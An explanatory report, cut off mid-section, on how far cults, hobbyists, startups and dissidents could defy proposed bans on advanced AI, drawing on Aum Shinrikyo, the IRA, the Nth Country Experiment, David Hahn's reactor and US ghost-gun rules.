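# How well small determined groups can pursue advanced AI despite legal bans

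## What would a ban on advanced AI forbid, and who might defy it?

A ban on advanced AI would forbid people to build, and in some versions to own, AI systems beyond a set size or level of ability. So far, these bans are only proposals. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have put forward bills against superintelligent AI, which is roughly AI that outperforms people at all or nearly all mental work. A group of researchers has also drafted an international agreement. The people behind these proposals fear that humans could not control such AI.

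Much of the debate about banning advanced AI concerns large companies and rival governments, but a ban would also have to stop small groups. A small group here means up to a few hundred people without state backing, with a budget of anywhere from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. How far such a group could get depends first on what the law forbids.

### Weights, training and chips

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill a one-terabyte drive, which can fit in a pocket. Anyone who has a copy of a model can make another, even if the original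 was very expensive to develop. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, and these are called open-weight models.

A computer sets a model's weights through training. It runs the model on a huge number of examples, repeatedly measuring how far the output is from what the developer wanted and adjusting the weights slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with fractional parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a three followed by 24 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second, they would take about twelve million years to do as many.

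Advanced AI models are trained on specialised chips. Computing hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week if they ran at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, takes thousands of chips.

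Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less computation than training it, and this difference matters a good deal for small groups. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so a thousand-word answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes roughly 3 × 10^14 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses as much computation as about three billion such answers.

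### What the proposals say

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the broadest American bill on 23 September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Press accounts mostly wrote "exceeds", which is narrower. The ban also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance, so a model might be illegal because of what a competent owner could turn it into.

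The ban also covers systems that fall short of that definition but have any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the bill's text. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits. The ban on possession may matter most for small groups, because they can possess a model without having trained one.

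Besides the permanent ban, the bill would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI, which the section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The maximum sentence would be 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the bill's sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, criminal liability would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

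ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the trade outlet Forkast counted no cosponsors before the November elections. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

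The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted, would restrict AI training according to how much computation it uses. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Separate rules would govern post-training, the further training of an existing model, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement.

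The draft would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a registered facility open to inspection, and would give governments 120 days to find and move existing ones. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task over any network. The last condition is meant to stop people from evading the rule by spreading chips across many addresses. The cluster limit also reinforces the training limit, because 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

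An agreement of this sort binds states. It would apply to a cult or a startup only through the criminal law that each state passed to carry it out, as the United States did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under one clause, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. If a national law copied that clause, a defendant would have little room to argue that the purpose was harmless.

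The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) is a third, older and blunter proposal. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and energy costs, but existing centres could keep running. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense power supply or liquid cooling, and sites of any size that develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A few racks in a warehouse would probably not be covered.

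| Limit | What would happen at the limit | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs a report and approval | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling on further training of models that predate the agreement | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on any training run | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 operations | Work on systems at or above this pauses | Sanders and Casar |
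| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must sit in registered, monitored facilities | Scher and colleagues |
| 20 megawatts | No new building or upgrading above this, given dense power or liquid cooling | U.S. Senate bill S. 4214 |

None of this is law, though some AI rules are. The European Union's AI Act is in force, and Forkast reports that regulators have used it to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. A California law calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September 2026 the governor ordered officials to implement it faster, according to ABC News. Neither law makes it a crime just to train a large model. Congress has done little. A broader federal framework, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, has circulated as a discussion draft with a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

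### Limits on compute and bans on capability

The two main proposals rest on different kinds of rule, and the difference determines who would be breaking the law and when they would know it. Both inspectors and hobbyists can calculate a training run's compute before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. They can then tell whether the run will cross a legal threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 FLOP as the monitoring level partly because nobody is likely to use that much by accident.

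A limit on capability is hard to apply in advance, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists. By then somebody has the weights and can copy them. Scher's team would prefer to regulate capability, but settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models over time. To counter this, the draft restricts research on such methods and lets officials lower the thresholds quickly.

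A ban on capability does not weaken in this way, but it is hard to say which models it covers. Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the Sanders–Casar bill, argues that it would outlaw models already in use. The argument looks sound given the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, offers further support. It cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems did 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A court or the new department might read "automate" more narrowly. If they did not, and if any downloadable model had the banned capability, everyone with a copy would be breaking the law the day it took effect.

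### Who would break the law, and to do what

Four kinds of group might try, and they differ in motive, in money and in how much they have to hide.

Members of a cult put their beliefs above the law. They may see a superintelligent machine as a god or a rescuer, or they may want the catastrophe that legislators fear. A twenty-year prison sentence does little to deter someone who expects the world to end sooner than that. Because members hand over their savings and work for nothing, a large cult can reach a budget of tens of millions of dollars, the top of the range. It must hide nearly everything, sometimes even from members who have doubts.

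Hobbyists mostly want to see whether they can build advanced AI. They spend about as much as a boat or a used car costs, and they like to show one another the results, so they are bad at keeping secrets. Many would presumably obey a ban if they could tell what it prohibited. They would be hard to police because there are so many of them.

A startup wants profit and can raise millions, but its investors, banks, suppliers and customers all have to know something about what it does, so it cannot hide for long and still sell anything. It would probably look for a loophole or a friendlier country well before it tried to work in secret. The bill's ban on funding and threat of dissolution would hurt it more than they would hurt the other groups.

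Dissidents think the ban is wrong, perhaps because it leaves the strongest AI to governments and a few chartered firms. They depend on irregular donations. They need to hide their names and equipment, but they want to publish their model, because the point of their protest is to let anyone download it. Real groups will mix these types; for example, a startup can have a cult's convictions.

Any of these groups might attempt one of four things, which require very different amounts of resources. Running a forbidden model requires the fewest, namely a copy of the weights and enough chips for inference. Scher and colleagues do not try to stop people from running models whose weights are already public, because they think that would be impossible. The Sanders–Casar bill would make running such a model a crime if it had a listed trait. Another option is to modify an existing model by training it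 further, to add a skill or change its behaviour. Small changes need little compute, and the 10^23 ceiling is meant to restrict large ones.

Research to improve AI methods is limited mainly by the number of researchers. GovAI estimates that thousands work at the frontier, though AI systems now do part of their work. The draft agreement would forbid this research where it advances general AI, while the summary by Sanders and Casar has no such clause. Training a new frontier model is by far the most expensive of the four and would exceed every compute limit in the table.

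A ban can also succeed or fail by degrees, and the verdict may differ for each group and each task:

- The ban has deterred a group if the group never starts, or gives up before it has anything of consequence.
- It has delayed the group if the same result arrives, but clearly later than it would have without the law.
- It has confined the group to poor results if the group makes something that falls well short of what it was after.
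- It has displaced the group abroad if the work moves to a country without a ban and carries on there.
- It has failed if the group reaches its goal at home, at about the time and quality it would have managed anyway.

The value of the middle three depends on the ban's purpose. Delay helps if the law only has to give safety researchers more time, which is how Scher and colleagues describe the purpose of a halt that might last decades. But they also hold that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, the ban fails if a project moves abroad and finishes there, even if little such work continues at home.

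## What did cults and armed groups achieve with forbidden weapons?

No ban on advanced AI exists yet, so no group has defied one. Cults and armed groups that pursued forbidden weapons faced a similar problem, because they had to do hard technical work without a state's help and at the risk of a police raid. The fullest case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to acquire biological, chemical and nuclear weapons between 1990 and 1995 and killed more than twenty people with nerve gas.

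Aum was much bigger and richer than a small group in the sense used here. Its failures might be reassuring, since a group with less money should do worse, but that depends on why Aum failed.

### Aum's people, money and results

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, started the yoga and meditation group that became Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and assets of about $1 billion. Followers signed over their savings and sometimes their homes. The cult also sold computers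 and noodles, charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and took $9.2 million from one community in return for agreeing to leave.

Aum deliberately recruited scientists. The cult organized itself like a government, and its science minister, Hideo Murai, had studied physics at Osaka University and done research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had done doctoral research in virology.

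Murai's ministry had more than 300 members, but the leaders did most of the key weapons work themselves. Bleek counts roughly a dozen who personally took part in killings and attacks, while many of the ordinary followers who staffed the plants probably didn't know what the plants were for. Aum spent millions of dollars on these weapons, a small part of its fortune. The people who built Aum's weapons were therefore about as few as a small group, but they had an unusually rich organization funding them.

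Aum turned to mass killing after an election defeat. Its leader, Asahara, ran candidates for parliament in February 1990, spent millions on the campaign and won hardly any votes. By April he was telling followers that most of humanity could not be saved, and Aum was setting up laboratories for biological weapons.

Aum's biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. In 1990 the cult released large quantities of what it took to be botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. The product had already failed to affect mice in the cult's own tests, and a follower who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms. In 1993 Aum tried again with the bacterium that causes anthrax and also failed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous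 strain of either organism.

The chemists did better. Tsuchiya and Endo secretly made sarin, a nerve agent, in 1993. In June 1994 cult members released it in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains. That attack sickened more than 6,000 people and killed 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by Aum in all. The chemical programme was still only a partial success, because the cult never learned to aim its weapons precisely and did not start the war Asahara had hoped for.

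Aum's nuclear effort produced nothing. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations learned from Australian police files that the cult had bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia, in an area with a known uranium deposit, and had told a geologist that it wanted to ship the ore out in drums. Investigators also found that the cult's construction minister, who made 21 trips to Russia, had written "how much is a nuclear warhead?" in his notes, with several prices. They could not tell whether he had ever asked a seller. Other leaders visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines.

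### Why the chemists succeeded and the biologists failed

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of these programmes comes from interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek draws on these interviews and worked on the early stages of the study, so his account is not fully independent of theirs. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and Danzig and colleagues warn that gaps remain.

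Skill is part of the explanation. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who said at the launch of the study that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Tsuchiya was working in his own field, but Endo had trained on viruses, and Aum's biological weapons depended on bacteria. The chemists could also buy suitable equipment and materials on the open market.

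Secrecy caused Aum two problems that a legitimate laboratory would not have had. First, it made the shortage of skill worse. The cult had thousands of educated followers, but the leaders kept the work among themselves, which protected it from informers but shut out nearly everyone else who might have known how to do it. Second, Aum avoided ordinary scientific suppliers of bacteria, apparently because police might later trace an order, so it worked with material of uncertain quality.

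Asahara's leadership was another cause of failure. A strict hierarchy let him start and fund programmes without argument, but he gave the work to people he liked, some of whom were poor judges of it. Project leaders exaggerated their progress to please him. This probably helps to explain why the biological programme went on to mass production and attacks without good evidence that it had made anything harmful. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the chemical and nuclear work, likewise blame capricious leadership, along with fantastical thinking and ideological limits that the cult set for itself. These causes are hard to rank. Bleek considers the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that if Aum had fixed one fault, others would still have stopped it.

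The chemists were rushed too. Asahara ordered the sarin for the subway attack only two days beforehand, when he learned that a police raid was likely. According to Danzig and his colleagues, the chemical programme was more capable than that attack made it appear, and with more time the cult might have killed many more people.

Aum was persistent, returning to these weapons after accidents, failed attacks and at least one complete shutdown. The study's rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's history suggests that these times are too short for a group working in secret. Its biologists had nothing to show after three years, and four years passed between the first laboratories and the deaths in Matsumoto.

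### Why the police did not act sooner

In November 1989, Aum members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and infant son, and the case stayed unsolved until 1995. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell, and officers collected samples that no one tested until after the subway attack. Takashi Kakimi, who took over the criminal bureau of Japan's National Police Agency in September 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not see Aum as dangerous at the time.

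After the Matsumoto attack, local detectives focused on a city resident as their suspect. By August 1994 they had also learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin, according to a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*. On 16 November the police laboratory reported traces of sarin in soil collected next to Aum's main compound.

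The raid came four months later. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) reports that Kakimi's bureau drew up a search plan within nine days. On 15 December senior officials discussed it for an hour and judged it premature. In late February they settled on early March for the search. On 17 March they effectively agreed on the 22nd, but Aum attacked on the 20th.

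The officials had reasons for each delay. The plan relied on two cases of unlawful confinement in which the evidence was too weak for arrests. Only police forces in prefectures where Aum had committed a crime could investigate it, so the Tokyo force, which had the people and equipment for a large raid, stayed out until Aum abducted a man in the capital in February 1995. Commanders also feared that officers would die in a raid on a nerve gas plant. According to Kakimi's book, Aum had six followers in the Tokyo police, and US Senate staff found that soldiers who belonged to Aum had warned it about the raid.

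The police also could not prosecute Aum for making nerve gas because no Japanese law specifically prohibited it, according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). This limits what we can learn about bans from the case, even though Aum's chemists spent years making the gas. A law against possession, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, might have let the police seek a warrant on the soil samples alone, but it would not have addressed the divided jurisdictions or the informers.

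The little enforcement that happened had large effects. In autumn 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992, a delay of more than a year. Danzig and his colleagues conclude that even occasional or merely expected police action "highly disrupted" the programmes, although it never deterred the cult for good. But in 1995 the fear of a raid apparently led Aum to attack the subway in the hope of preventing one.

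### An armed group that could learn

Engineers in the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, worked for decades under much heavier pressure from police and soldiers. They designed and improved home-made mortars for almost as long as the organisation was active. In 1985 an IRA mortar attack killed nine police officers in Newry, and in 1991 a mortar bomb exploded in the garden of 10 Downing Street while the prime minister was meeting ministers inside.

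*The Provisional Irish Republican Army* attributes this record to tactical need, good organisation, and access to materials, expertise and places to work. A general headquarters planned major attacks and local brigades carried out many of the others, so the people who built the weapons were clearly separate from those who used them. The border also helped, because the British army could not search workshops in the Republic of Ireland.

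Repeated use gave the engineers feedback that Aum's biologists lacked. When a mortar missed or misfired, the unit firing it could see the failure, and the designers could change the next version. Even a favourite of the leader could not pretend for long that a failed design worked. When Aum's biologists released their products, nobody died, and they could not tell which of many possible faults was to blame.

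The comparison between the IRA and Aum is limited because mortars are an old technology that armies have published a good deal about, whereas Aum was attempting things that few people outside government laboratories had done. The IRA also had sympathisers who would hide people and equipment, help that Aum, which kidnapped its own members, couldn't count on. The IRA's success shows that an illegal organisation can do patient engineering, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one could master a new science.

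Ackerman (2016) compared the IRA and Aum with the other cases in the special issue and concluded that at least some violent groups are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering". In a summary of the findings, Rivinius (2016), in *Designing Danger*, lists five features that may mark the groups most likely to succeed:

- They have a taste for risk.
- They can commit substantial resources for a long time.
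- They do their research through a specialised unit in a fairly secure place.
- They keep going after setbacks.
- They have the necessary expertise or can get it without much trouble.

Ackerman presents these as hypotheses that still need testing. Aum had the first four, but it had the fifth, the right expertise, only in chemistry. This fits the difference in results between its chemical and biological programmes, though the list leaves out the quality of leadership, which other researchers stress.

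Rivinius also reports that groups tend to attempt this sort of engineering when they need a technology and cannot buy it, which was arguably the IRA's situation. Cutting off supply can therefore push a determined group to build the technology itself, which may help or hurt the authorities depending on how well the group builds it.

### Can a technology be uninvented?

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, meaning skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice or from other practitioners and that written instructions do not convey. If a technology depends heavily on such skill, published instructions help outsiders less than they seem to, and a ban may achieve more by breaking up the community of practitioners than by trying to suppress documents.

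*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), the best-known version of this argument, disputes the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but argue that the judgement of experienced designers exists only in those designers. If governments stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without successors, they argue, the bomb would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who wanted one would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

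*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, describes the history behind it. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project at first thought that designing the bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material, and one of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet programme set out to copy it, which took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

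This evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters, but it does not separate its effect from other causes. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and that alone might account for much of the four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention this difficulty. Their interviews with American weapons designers provide more direct evidence. The designers insisted that their computer programs had not replaced human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience.

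The argument also has an exception that is important here. The research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and South Africa's small secret programme had done so to some extent. Tacit knowledge matters most when a government wants reliable weapons, so a group that would settle for something crude needs less of it.

### Three physicists and a library

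The American government had already investigated part of this question in the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, named for the worry at the time about which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the project's declassified records, with most of the technical content blacked out.

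David Pipkorn and David Dobson, both recent PhDs, began the work, and Robert Selden joined in 1965, before Pipkorn left. None of them had experience in weapons design. Under the rules, they had to design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence in foreign affairs, even if it had only a few. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the monitoring committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow might reveal that the designers were on the right track.

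The managers expected the job to take a year, but it took the physicists, working part-time, about three. Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Reviewers at the laboratory pointed out that this was a scientist's reason, which a government in a hurry would not share. James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, later told the two physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

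So a few able people can work out a design that others have kept secret, provided they know it can be built and have a good library. The Manhattan Project's physicists had neither advantage. The result should have alarmed anyone who relied on secrecy alone to keep the bomb from spreading.

The experiment did not test whether the three could have built what they designed. They assumed factories, explosives plants and staff that existed only on paper. By one estimate in their report, a plant to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money) and employed several hundred people. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, complained in the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) about headlines saying they had built a bomb, which they had not done "in any sense of the term".

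Frank said that the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that three picked at random could have repeated the work. Dobson and Selden were confident in their design, but people who had designed real bombs had to confirm that it would work. A secret group would have no such people to ask, so it would have to run a test or trust its own judgement, as Aum's biologists did.

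The experiment and the uninvention argument therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment concerns a workable design on paper, while the argument concerns the long work of turning designs into dependable weapons. The gap between design and working product may be different for AI, since anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them exactly, which no one can do with a bomb.

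### Would a better-run group have succeeded?

Aum's failures are reassuring only if other groups would repeat them. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups "may navigate these challenges less ineptly". A group could avoid several of Aum's mistakes by recruiting the right specialist and believing its own test results.

The strongest support for this view is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, attributes them to a single highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. If that is right, one person with the proper training did what Aum could not do with millions of dollars. But he learned his skills and found his materials in a government laboratory that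 employed him to work on anthrax, so the case is stronger evidence of the danger from insiders than of the danger from groups that start from nothing.

Others read Aum's record the opposite way. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that if a group with such resources, staff and motivation failed, biological weapons capable of mass killing must be much harder to make than many people claimed. Milton Leitenberg made a similar case in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, and complained that false stories about the cult's abilities had led officials to draw the wrong lesson from a complete failure. Both are right about how hard the work was for Aum, but they can't tell how much of that difficulty came from Asahara's leadership.

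However, some of Aum's bad management probably came from the traits that let it decide on mass murder, such as obedience to one man and contempt for outside opinion, which are also bad for science. Danzig and his colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill, and expect hierarchy to distort their judgement too. The IRA had better engineers and better habits, and there is no sign that it ever tried to make a nerve agent or a biological weapon. This gives some reason to think that groups combining Aum's aims with the IRA's competence are rare, though two cases can't rule them out or show how rare they are.

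Extremism and incompetence are also less closely linked when the forbidden work is less repellent. Few good microbiologists want to help poison a city, but a talented engineer might join an illegal AI project out of curiosity, for money, or because they believed the law was wrong, and wouldn't have to obey a cult leader to do so.

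## How well have bans held against hobbyists and dissidents?

Hobbyists want to see whether they can make something, and dissidents want to read, publish or talk without permission. Bans have held well against some of these people and hardly at all against others. Much of the difference comes from whether people have to build the banned thing or can copy it.

Building something takes tools, skill and materials, and each additional one takes more materials. A government can ration those materials and license the people who sell them. Copying a text or a program takes only an original and a way to duplicate it. Once a few thousand people have copies, a government would have to find them all, because one surviving copy is enough to start again. Many forbidden things fall between these two cases. A gun printed at home is a physical object made from a computer file, and an illegal satellite connection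 depends on a smuggled dish and a company's network.

### A reactor without fuel

In the early 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in suburban Detroit, tried to build a breeder reactor in his mother's potting shed. Breeder reactors make new nuclear fuel as they run. Hahn had earned the Boy Scouts' atomic energy merit badge at fourteen and paid for his experiments with after-school jobs. *The Radioactive Boy Scout* (Silverstein, 1998) describes how Hahn wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as "Professor Hahn" and got useful advice from an official there. He also collected small amounts of radioactive material, often under false names.

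American law let anyone read the physics in a library but controlled the materials. Those controls kept Hahn from building a working reactor, because he knew he had no hope of getting enough enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction. He arranged what he had to resemble a textbook diagram and watched the radiation rise over several weeks. When his Geiger counter began to detect it five doors from his mother's house, he got scared and started to dismantle the pile.

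The controls did not help anyone find Hahn. In August 1994 police answered a call about a young man who seemed to be stealing tyres, searched Hahn's car and found a locked toolbox that he warned them was radioactive. State health officials did not interview him until Thanksgiving. By the time they surveyed the shed, his mother, afraid of losing her home, had thrown out most of the dangerous material with the household rubbish. The federal clean-up in June 1995 cost about $60,000, and officials thought the experiments could have put 40,000 residents at risk.

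One person defied the controls and built nothing that worked, but he still created a hazard, and the authorities learned of it by luck. Dave Minnaar, the state radiation expert on the case, said these were "conditions that regulatory agencies never envision", because the agencies presumed that ordinary people could not get the materials. A more skilled amateur would have faced the same shortage of uranium. So would the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment, who designed a plausible bomb from open literature, if they had tried to build one.

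### Guns made at home

Guns need no rare ingredient, and far more people make them. A privately made firearm, or "ghost gun", is made or assembled by someone without a manufacturer's licence and usually has no serial number. Federal law has never banned the hobby, and Americans who may legally own a gun can generally make one for themselves. The law is meant to keep guns from people who would fail a background check, but for years companies avoided it by selling nearly complete kits that did not legally count as guns.

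The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counts the privately made firearms that police recover and submit for tracing. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, published in January 2025, gives the totals in the table below. The totals include conversion devices, which are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. The law treats these devices themselves as machine guns. The last column excludes them.

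| Year | Privately made firearms recovered and traced | Of which conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | no figure | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | no figure | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

A new ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 classed most kits as firearms, so their makers had to get a licence, stamp serial numbers on the parts and run background checks on buyers. The total rose by less than 1% in 2023, after growing by more than 40% in each of the previous five years. Without the conversion devices, it fell by about 11%, although ATF's tables give different counts of these devices.

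The rule worked mainly by pressuring a few companies. One manufacturer, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, according to The Trace (2024), a newsroom that covers gun violence. Polymer80 closed in 2024 after lawsuits and a collapse in sales. Everytown, a gun control group, found that police recovered 43% fewer of its guns in 2024 than in 2022. But at least four of twelve online retailers known for kits still offered them when The Trace (2025) checked, and a former ATF expert thought those four were probably breaking the rule.

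David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, argues that the fall in sales shows most buyers were not hobbyists. Anyone who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit and enjoy finishing it, so hobbyists, he says, should have kept buying. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because some hobbyists object on principle to serial numbers and records and might have stopped buying too.

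Most local counts also fell. Baltimore police recovered 516 ghost guns in 2022 and 347 in 2023, and New York's count fell from 436 to 400. But Chicago police kept finding about 400 a year after Illinois passed its own law in 2022, according to the Chicago Tribune's *CPD recovering a steady number of ghost guns*. California has the longest run of recent data. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) records 8,877 crime guns without serial numbers in 2025, 13% fewer than a year earlier and 33% below the 2021 peak. They still made up about one in six crime guns recorded that year. California had also passed its own strict laws and sued manufacturers, so the federal rule can't be credited with the whole decline.

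The rule has been in litigation for most of its existence. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the challengers said the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover such guns, but the majority found that it covered at least some kits. The justices left room for later disputes over particular products, as Howe noted in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, and did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. On 17 August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that it was not, because it infringed the right to bear arms and was too vague. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), his order protected only one manufacturer, Defense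 Distributed, and the members of one gun rights group who want some of the company's products, so everyone else still had to obey the rule.

### From kits to printers

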